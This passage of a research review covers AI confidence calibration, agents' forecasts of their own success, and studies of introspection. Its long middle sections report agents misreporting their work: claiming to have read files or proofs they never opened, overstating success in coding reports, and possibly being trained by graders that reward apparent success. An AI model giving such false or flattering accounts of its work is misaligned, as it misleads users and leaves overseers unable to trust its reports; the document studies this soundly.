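*TokenCast*'s advantage depends on having examples of similar tasks. On a separate collection of assistant tasks, when it had no examples of the type being tested, its errors in predicting remaining token use were 1.47 times those of the agents' own estimates. With 20 examples of that type, they fell to 0.85 times. A company starting on a new kind of task could therefore use the agent's own estimates at first, then switch to an outside forecaster after a few dozen tasks.

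## Confidence in being right or succeeding

Researchers can't check a model's stated confidence from one answer, the way a harness can check a forecast of token use by counting the tokens. If a model is 80% sure of an answer that turns out to be wrong, the 80% may still have been reasonable, because one in five answers given with that confidence ought to be wrong. Researchers therefore have to compare many statements of confidence with the outcomes, and the result depends partly on which cases they include.

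### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Discrimination* is how well a model gives higher confidence to successes than to failures, whatever the absolute level. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

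*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures calibration. Researchers sort the statements into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the success rate there:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |confidence_b − success rate_b|,

where n_b is the number of statements in bin b and n is the total. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the probability it believes.

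Suppose an agent succeeds on 22 of 100 tasks, stating 90% confidence on each success and 73% on each failure. The table compares the agent with a forecaster that always says 22%, and with a harness that has learned to convert the agent's 90% to 100% and its 73% to 0%.

| | Agent | Always 22% | Agent, reinterpreted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 77% | 22% | 22% |
| ECE | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
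| Brier score | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent ranks every task correctly, but its Brier score is much worse than that of a forecaster that can't tell one task from another. Someone deciding which results to check by hand would still prefer the agent. Past results can correct its error of scale, as they can for the earlier length forecasts that were always ten times too low.

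A low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence of self-knowledge on its own, because a model can achieve it by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − ECE to score how well models evaluate their answers, so such a model would get full marks.

### Confidence in answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know". According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026), that work showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

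For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option multiple-choice questions to compare 15 more recent models. Some were maths or spatial puzzles, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

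Part of a good Brier score comes from being right. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% every time would have given it a score of about 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer, who answered 70.5% correctly, would have scored about 0.208 with a constant figure, and so gained more from varying it than Gemini did. But some of this separation needs no self-knowledge, because anyone can see that working out the colour of a kiosk is harder than doing a sum.

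Not all models are overconfident, and Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found a large difference in calibration between two newer models, which each answered 41 questions three times from a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were marked correct. Claude Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence for 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and 95% of those were correct. Its 20 answers with confidence in the eighties were less reliable, at 65% correct. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the true gap between GPT's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.

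The gap between predicted and actual success was far larger on problems that nobody had solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate of its chance of settling each one was 62%. It settled nine, or 10%, although the attempt lasted almost three weeks and used several instances in parallel. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

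The estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because five of the nine successes came from two arguments, each of which settled a group of linked problems.

The way researchers choose problems can also create overconfidence. A model that picks the conjectures it is most confident about will tend to pick ones it has overestimated, so Khaitan and colleagues' 51-point gap may not apply to problems a mathematician gives it. The August 2025 leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) showed calibration errors of 34 to 89 points, but the exam included only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. A model well calibrated on ordinary exams would look overconfident on questions selected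 this way.

### Will the agent succeed?

An agent's success depends on a sequence of actions, so Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems than SWE-bench Verified. One agent wrote each repair, and separate agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. Before the repair, an estimator could read the repository but not run or change anything. After the repair, an estimator read the finished code, again without running tests. In another condition, the estimator was told to look for bugs in the finished repair before giving its estimate.

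| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The study's best-known result is that Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Its forecasts before the work were even worse, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another. The lowest Brier score for any model and method was 0.26, which Claude achieved after looking for bugs. Always stating Claude's actual success rate would have given a better score of 0.20.

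Surprisingly, all three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, when they had a finished repair to examine. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the models from what makes the task hard. On a task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the estimator asked before the work gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that an agent could find the right setting name without an outside reference. The estimator that saw the repair found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the repair failed.

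The pattern is only suggestive, because none of the differences is statistically significant. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the confidence intervals are wide. Claude's score of 0.64 before the work has a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.78, which includes chance. The safer conclusion is that reading the finished repair did not noticeably help.

Looking for bugs reduced every model's overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, but GPT's estimates fell by about as much for good repairs (11 points) as for bad ones (12). A harness could get the same effect by subtracting a constant from the ordinary reviewer's estimates, at $0.23 per review instead of $0.52. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for bad repairs and 8 for good ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, which suggests that those reviewers found real faults, although these differences aren't statistically significant. In one case where the reviewer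 did find a fault, an ordinary reviewer had given a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still drop the new field and gave it 25%, and the fix failed.

A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's repairs higher. GPT gave its own repairs 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's repairs 91% and its own 72%. This may be because GPT's repairs were better.

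### How estimates change during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and the other two models' averages fell as well. These doubts might have been useful if they had been stronger in runs that were going wrong. Instead, confidence fell about equally in successes and failures, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successes (46 points against 38). A harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many good ones. (The agents in *BAGEN* erred the other way and kept rating doomed runs feasible until late.)

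*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtained more encouraging results from eight newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model controlled a simulated agent in a home or office and attempted 100 tasks, such as closing a door and then sitting down. In about half the runs, the simulator introduced faults, such as making the agent drop an object. The agent reported which requirements it had met so far, whether its last action had made progress, and which requirements it expected to have met by the end. It gave a confidence figure for every report.

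The models at first forecast almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the actual outcome. All eight were more accurate in reports made after the run than in forecasts made before it, though still too optimistic. Their judgements of current progress became less accurate, and late in the run they overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that progress is easy to report early, when almost nothing is done, and harder later, when the agent has to check each new action and whether earlier results still hold.

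Many errors came from counting an action as progress without checking its result. One agent had to wash its face and eat some bread. It picked up an aubergine, ate it, concluded that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 96% confidence. When a false report of progress coincided with a change in the forecast, predicted completion rose by an average of 31 points and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.

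Several differences in design may explain why the later estimates were more useful here than in the coding study:

- The simulated agents judged their own runs with their full history in view, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the job to separate agents.
- After each action, the simulated agent received an image and a description of its surroundings, which often showed whether a requirement had been met. The coding estimators couldn't run the tests that decided success.
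- Confidence has a different meaning in the two studies. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, it is the probability that a report is exactly right, so an agent can be 95% confident and correct in reporting that it failed.

The tasks also varied more, from waving a hand to completing several dependent steps. General knowledge is enough to tell which of those is easier, which probably helps explain why AUROC was already between 0.72 and 0.87 before the work began.

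Yang and colleagues then corrected the scale of the confidence figures. For each model and type of report, they fitted

q′ = σ(a × logit(q) + b),

where q is the stated confidence and q′ the corrected one. The logit turns a probability into log-odds, ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. They chose a and b on some tasks and tested them on others. ECE for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's forecasts before the work fell from 55% to 13%, and it fell for every other model and type of report too.

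Correction cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's expected calibration error (ECE) from 20% to 0.03% on whether the last action had made progress. This was the most impressive correction but the least useful, because the corrected confidence figures gave no useful indication of which reports to check. The model's AUROC on this question was only 0.53, barely better than chance, so the correction had moved all its confidence figures close to its average accuracy.

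### Token probabilities and probes

Stated confidence is text the model writes, such as "80%". A *token probability* is the probability the model assigns to a possible next token. It can be high because the wording is predictable, even if the content is doubtful. Probes, like those that predicted output length, use the model's activations. Only stated confidence is a self-report, and the three measures can disagree.

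They did disagree in the small model that Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained to predict its success. Qwen2.5-7B acted in three text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Before training, its token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three. Hathidara then rewarded the model for stating confidence close to the eventual outcome of the run, using a reward based on the Brier score:

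reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the confidence stated at a given step and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Afterwards, stated confidence was the better predictor everywhere.

| | Stated confidence, before training | Stated confidence, after training | Number of steps and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Adventure games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
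| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These figures are AUROCs. The method in the last column uses no statement from the model, yet it does better in two of the three environments. In a further experiment, Hathidara let the agent attempt the same task several times. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. It had mostly learned which tasks were hard for it. A harness can use that to decide which tasks to hand to a person, but it is less useful for stopping a run that has gone wrong.

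*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared how well token probabilities and probes predicted success for three small open models on three kinds of coding task. One probe used the average of the activations at the end of each action, and another used measures of how far the activations moved between steps. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of these two probes had the highest AUROC (0.70 to 0.84) and the model's overall token probability had the lowest (0.45 to 0.70).

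The activations evidently contain information about success that a simple average of token probabilities misses. However, each model attempted each task only once, so the probes may have been detecting the task's difficulty rather than how the attempt was going. Mammen and colleagues didn't ask the models for their confidence, so it is unknown whether the models could have reported what the probes found. The timing of the signals also matters. These probes used the whole run, and *Last Step Matters* (2026), which followed uncertainty signals through long research tasks, concludes that early signals cannot predict failure.

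### Acting on confidence without stating it

Models learn from much human writing about being sure or unsure, so a plausible statement of confidence may not reflect anything inside the model. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided relying on such statements by adapting tests that psychologists use on animals. Both tests are games in which a model does better if it can use information about its own knowledge.

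In the *Delegate Game*, a model tries to maximise its team's score by answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. It first sees how the teammate did on 50 other questions. A model with a usable sense of its own confidence should keep the questions it is likely to get right and pass on the rest. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could check whether they kept the ones they had answered correctly. He also adjusted for visible signs of difficulty, such as subject and question length.

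Many of the 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, showed an effect, but the correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded about 0.3 after the adjustments. The decisions correlated more strongly with the models' uncertainty, measured by the spread of their token probabilities across the answer options in the earlier test. This correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. Ackerman suggests that an earlier internal signal may influence both the probabilities and the decision. He doesn't conclude that models read their token probabilities, which they compute only at the final layer.

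The models used this signal poorly. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on those. OpenAI's models rarely delegated. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

The *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model can predict which answer it would give. The prompt repeats a question from the earlier test and tells the model that its previous answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the previous answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Since any change of prompt can alter an answer, Ackerman compared the results with a version that described the previous response as "lost in transmission".

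Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best only about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require. Ackerman checked whether they were guessing, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions. When they changed an answer, for instance, they tended to switch to the option they had ranked second in the earlier test. However, the game has no outside observer for comparison. A different model that found the same answer most plausible could also have avoided it, without knowing anything about the model that gave it.

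## Accounts of work already done

Models often misjudge their token use because nobody has given them a count. An agent that misreports which files it read, however, usually has the correct information in its context, because every file it opened and the output of every test it ran appeared there as tool results. It could report this work correctly by consulting its transcript. Anyone else with the transcript could do the same, so an accurate report needs no privileged access. The exceptions are runs in which the harness has shortened the transcript or another agent did part of the work.

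These reports also differ from forecasts of success, which can be reasonable even when the attempt fails. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is overclaiming, even if the rest of its work is good.

Suppose a user asks an agent to review 100 files and explain how it went about it, and the agent opens only 60. It could then report in three ways:

- "I read all 100 files" is a *false claim*.
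- "I reviewed the service and found two faults" is an *omission*, because the user will probably assume that the review was complete.
- "I read 60 files and did not open the other 40" is an *admission*.

If the agent had opened all 100 files, "I reviewed the service and found two faults" would be an honest summary. It would omit a lot of detail, but nothing the user needed to avoid a false impression. Because the same sentence can also be misleading, a reader can only tell whether it is honest by checking the transcript.

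### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overclaim. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five review jobs: a security audit (100 files), an infrastructure review (100), a release check for a payments service (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog (519). Each set of files contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. The prompts asked agents to state the scope of their review and did not pressure them to lie.

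Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' harnesses, and four open models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. This rule is lenient, since a search that returned one such line was enough, and reading by a subagent (a helper given part of the job) also counted. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A stricter rule would have raised that figure, because in 17.8% of the runs where agents touched every file, they read less than half of the lines.

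Of the 774 incomplete runs, 52.8% ended in a false claim of a complete review, 27.5% in an omission and 19.6% in an admission. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and omissions as "misleading", which gives their headline figure of 80.4%.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: false claim | Incomplete runs: omission | Incomplete runs: admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
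| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
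| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Every model gave misleading reports in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for Luna. Opus 5's misleading reports always made an explicit false claim, while Grok's mostly failed to mention that the review was incomplete. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

In the most extreme case, Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In the release check, Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a module doesn't put its contents in the agent's context, and Terra had never opened 85 of them. Opus 5 gave an accurate account of one proof review. It reported reading 74 proofs line by line and named the 113 unread proofs that made up the main gap.

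### Missed defects and delegated work

A false claim to have read every file matters most when the unread files contain something important. In one release check, Opus 5 found three of the four defects and claimed to have read every module. It had not opened 46 files, one of which contained the fourth defect.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, false claim | 58.2% |
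| Incomplete, omission | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, admission | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The study's discussion describes this as the likelihood of missing at least one defect, but the figure is based on counts of individual defects. The extra misses come from incomplete reading, not from the false claim. Across all incomplete runs, agents missed 57.5% of the defects, almost the same as in the runs with false claims. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects in material they had fully read and only 1.8% of the others. Runs in which agents admitted that the review was incomplete had the highest miss rate, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. But users in those runs knew that the review had gaps and could have looked further.

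In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them raised the share of runs that touched every file from 43% to 67.5%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among incomplete runs, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. Users were still misled less often overall, with misleading reports falling from 276 of 600 runs to 183, because many more reviews were complete. The increased rate among incomplete runs is hard to interpret because delegation changed which runs were incomplete. Opus 5, for example, had only six left. The main agent may also never have seen what its subagents read. If it passes on a subagent's exaggeration, it has failed to check the claim, which is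 different from contradicting a record in its own context.

### How far to trust the judge

Smyth and colleagues measured which files an agent had touched without using a model. Classifying a report as a false claim, an omission or an admission takes more interpretation, so they used Claude Opus 4.8 for that. It judged each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report was a false claim or an omission, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure.

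A judge can be consistently wrong, though, and the study doesn't compare these verdicts with human ones. Some are debatable. For example, Gemini wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 proofs when it had opened only 21. The judge called this an omission, but another reader might call it a false claim.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that a model judge did badly at deciding whether logs of coding sessions supported the claims in agents' reports. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%. The judge accepted 67% of the claims, while they accepted only 36%. They therefore drew no conclusions from its estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. Opus 4.8 had an easier job because it received a list of the files that the agent had and had not touched and didn't have to search a log for evidence.

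The choice of tasks is a more serious limit on the 80.4% figure. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and scattered the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. The figure therefore applies to agents' reports on demanding reviews they left unfinished, not to their reports in general. The tasks were also developed mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

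### Reports in everyday coding

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. They began with claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and sorted 339 such claims into four categories and eleven types. A claim could belong to more than one.

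| Category | Claims | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Incomplete work presented as complete (110); a promised condition not handled (71); an intermediate result taken as proof (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Results of checks (21); actions (13); quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported causes (25); incorrect rules (17) |
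| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) |

Only 13 of the claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. Far more often, the agent had done real work but exaggerated what it achieved. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Another tested a plugin only with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to run in and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

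Correcting these problems took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, although a few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was presumably about software that still didn't work, which an accurate report from the agent wouldn't have changed.

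Because this sample contains only errors that users noticed, it can't show how common such errors are. To measure that, Yang and colleagues annotated a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.2%) and three or more in 57. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence or if the evidence contradicted it, so an agent that declares a bug fixed without adequate grounds has made an unfaithful claim even if the bug is fixed. The 37.2% therefore doesn't measure how often reports contain false statements, and it is an even worse measure of how often they overclaim.

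Yang and colleagues then built *FaithDetector*, which gives GPT-6 Astra a report, the record of the work that preceded it, and checks based on the error types above. They compared it with simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, *FaithDetector* caught 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, while the simple request caught 59.7%. Of the claims flagged, 90.9% were unfaithful with *FaithDetector* and 78.8% with the simple request. On the study's main score, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, *FaithDetector* reached 93.1% and the simple request 80.4%.

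These figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. A user who relied on the detector would still miss roughly one in eight of them. Some of its false alarms occurred because it required too much evidence. For example, it flagged an agent's report that installing a package had generated a lock file because nobody had confirmed the file existed, although installation normally creates one. The scores also depend on the researchers' annotations, which may share some of the detector's errors.

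### What a short report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection to ask how much of an agent's work its final report mentions. They matched each claim in a report to an action in the log, such as reading a file or running a command, and calculated

omission = 1 − (actions mentioned ÷ actions taken).

Across 5,115 sessions, the average omission rate was 0.906, so a typical report mentioned about one action in eleven. The rate was high largely because the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. An agent that wrote "I updated all ten configuration files" would get credit for one edit, even though the sentence accurately describes ten.

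A report can be brief and still be honest. One that listed all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and most users don't need to know about every directory the agent listed. An omission is misleading when the missing fact would change what the reader does next. A developer about to release a payments service needs to know that the agent skipped 85 modules, especially after asking about the scope of the review.

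A report that omitted many of the agent's actions was only a weak sign of trouble. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether an agent's report follows what it did or what it had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences made up of six broad kinds of action, such as reading, writing and executing, and measured how much of the report's sequence appeared, in order, in each of the other two. The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more closely its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). This fits the idea that agents sometimes report their intentions as though they had carried them out, but it is weak evidence of false claims because six categories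 can't distinguish the file an agent meant to edit from the one it edited.

One agent reported "All tests pass" although its log showed only searches through test files. Another said it had created a pull request, but it had not run any command that would create one.

### Developers' own measures

Anthropic and OpenAI both track false reports by their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a classifier for "lying about its own work". It flags only training episodes in which the model's final report clearly contradicts what it did. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.16% to 0.30% for more recent models and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate automated audit, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier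 models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports from a model about its actions, its access to tools or the checks it made. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model received a question that called for a search but had no working search tool, and Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

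OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, with another model simulating the results of their tool calls. A monitor flagged lower-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. OpenAI classes most overclaiming of success as lower-severity, but the flags cover many other kinds of misbehaviour, so these figures are not rates of overclaiming. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this suspicion may have made Astra's results look better than they would in real use.

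These measures suggest that newer models misreport their work less, but they don't show how often a user should expect a false report, because the rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's classifier flagged Fable 5 in about 0.20% of its training episodes, while Fable 5 made false claims in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. The classifier covers a wide range of tasks and doesn't flag ambiguous cases, whereas OverclaimBench concentrates on long reviews in which overclaiming is likely. OverclaimBench didn't include Fable 5.1 or Astra, so it isn't known whether the improvements extend to such reviews.

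### Why agents overclaim

An agent might have lost track of what it did. The tool results were once in its context, but it may be unable to tally hundreds of them accurately, just as models struggle to count the words in a long text. In a long run, parts of the record may also have dropped out of the context. The files for each OverclaimBench job fitted within the models' context windows, but the researchers didn't check whether everything an agent had read was still there when it wrote its report.

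Lost records could explain why an agent overlooked three files out of 100, but they hardly explain why one opened a single proof and claimed to have read 240. If lost records were the main cause, false claims should be most common in nearly complete reviews, where gaps are easiest to miss. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Researchers could test the explanation by asking an agent, right after a false claim, to list the files it had opened. A correct list would show that the agent still had the information when it made the claim.

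Careless summarising fits more of the evidence. An agent may write the kind of report that usually follows such a job without checking it against the transcript. The drift towards abandoned plans supports this explanation, as does an experiment by Smyth and colleagues, who gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. In some runs the model restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked every line. It seems to have described the proof it expected instead of the one it was given.

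But carelessness alone should also make agents underreport their work, and none of these studies is well suited to detecting that. OverclaimBench doesn't check whether agents that touched every file described their reviews as partial. Yang and colleagues started from users' complaints, and few users would complain that an agent had done more than it reported.

Training that rewards apparent success would explain errors that make the work look better than it was. If a grader sees only the final report, a false claim of a complete review can score as high as a true one, and admitting that the review was incomplete may score lower. Smyth and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues cite another system that learned to add assurances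 of success to its output, which raised its scores from a model judge but not its accuracy.

Differences between models also suggest that training matters. The four open models all worked in Claude Code, but 65% to 85% of their incomplete runs were misleading, depending on the model. But training could produce such differences without rewarding false claims, for example by making some models more careful than others.

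Carelessness and training can both explain false reports, because a model isn't rewarded for checking its report against the transcript if the grader never does so. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could give the same unfinished transcript to versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning and ask each to write the final report. Since the work would be identical, any increase in false claims would come from how the later version reports it.

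## Whether a report draws on the model's own state

Suppose a model says that its next answer will take about 300 tokens, and it takes 310. The report was accurate, but the model may have read a displayed figure or made a sensible guess from the question. To conclude that it knew this about itself, we need four premises:

- *Signal*: the model's activations contain information about the quantity.
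- *Accuracy*: the report matches the quantity.
- *Cause*: that information produces the report, so changing it would change the report.
- *Advantage*: an outsider with the same text could not do as well.

Most of the studies described so far test only accuracy. They compare a model's statement with a clock, a token count or a test result, so a model could pass by guessing well. A few are also relevant to another premise. For example, probes found a signal for remaining length, and *TokenCast* provided an outside forecaster to compare with the agents. But none of the studies of length, time, context or cost changed a model's internal state to see whether its reports changed too.

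A model's activations can contain information long before the model can report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine short numbered sentences. They altered its activations while it read one of them, then asked it which one. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a linear probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. The probe had learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had seen none. The model later improved without any such examples, and in the finished base model the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe also beat chance on a network with random weights, scoring 37.2%, so a probe's success is weak evidence of what a model can report.

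Accuracy doesn't show that the model's state caused the report, either. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to report how active one of its own neurons was at a given token, as a number from a small added output layer. On ordinary text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model processed the text. For neurons in late layers, the reports mostly didn't reflect the change. The model had apparently learned to predict the neuron's activity from other features that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call *causal bypass*.

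They fixed much of this by including overwritten values in the training, with the loss

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on overwritten values) + β × (drift from the original model).

The reports then followed the changes much better and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, where the accompanying features are less reliable. The skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

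Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that introspection requires a model to get information about its state through a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with a copy of the weights could run the model and see what it does. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that the model must represent its state as its own and not just react to it. An agent that only needs a reliable forecast of its token use doesn't need such a representation.

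### Comparison with another model's prediction

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The researchers asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be or whether a number would be odd or even, and then ran the prompts separately to check. The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning. Before fine-tuning, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same examples. If the examples were the only source of knowledge, both models should have learned to predict that behaviour about equally well.

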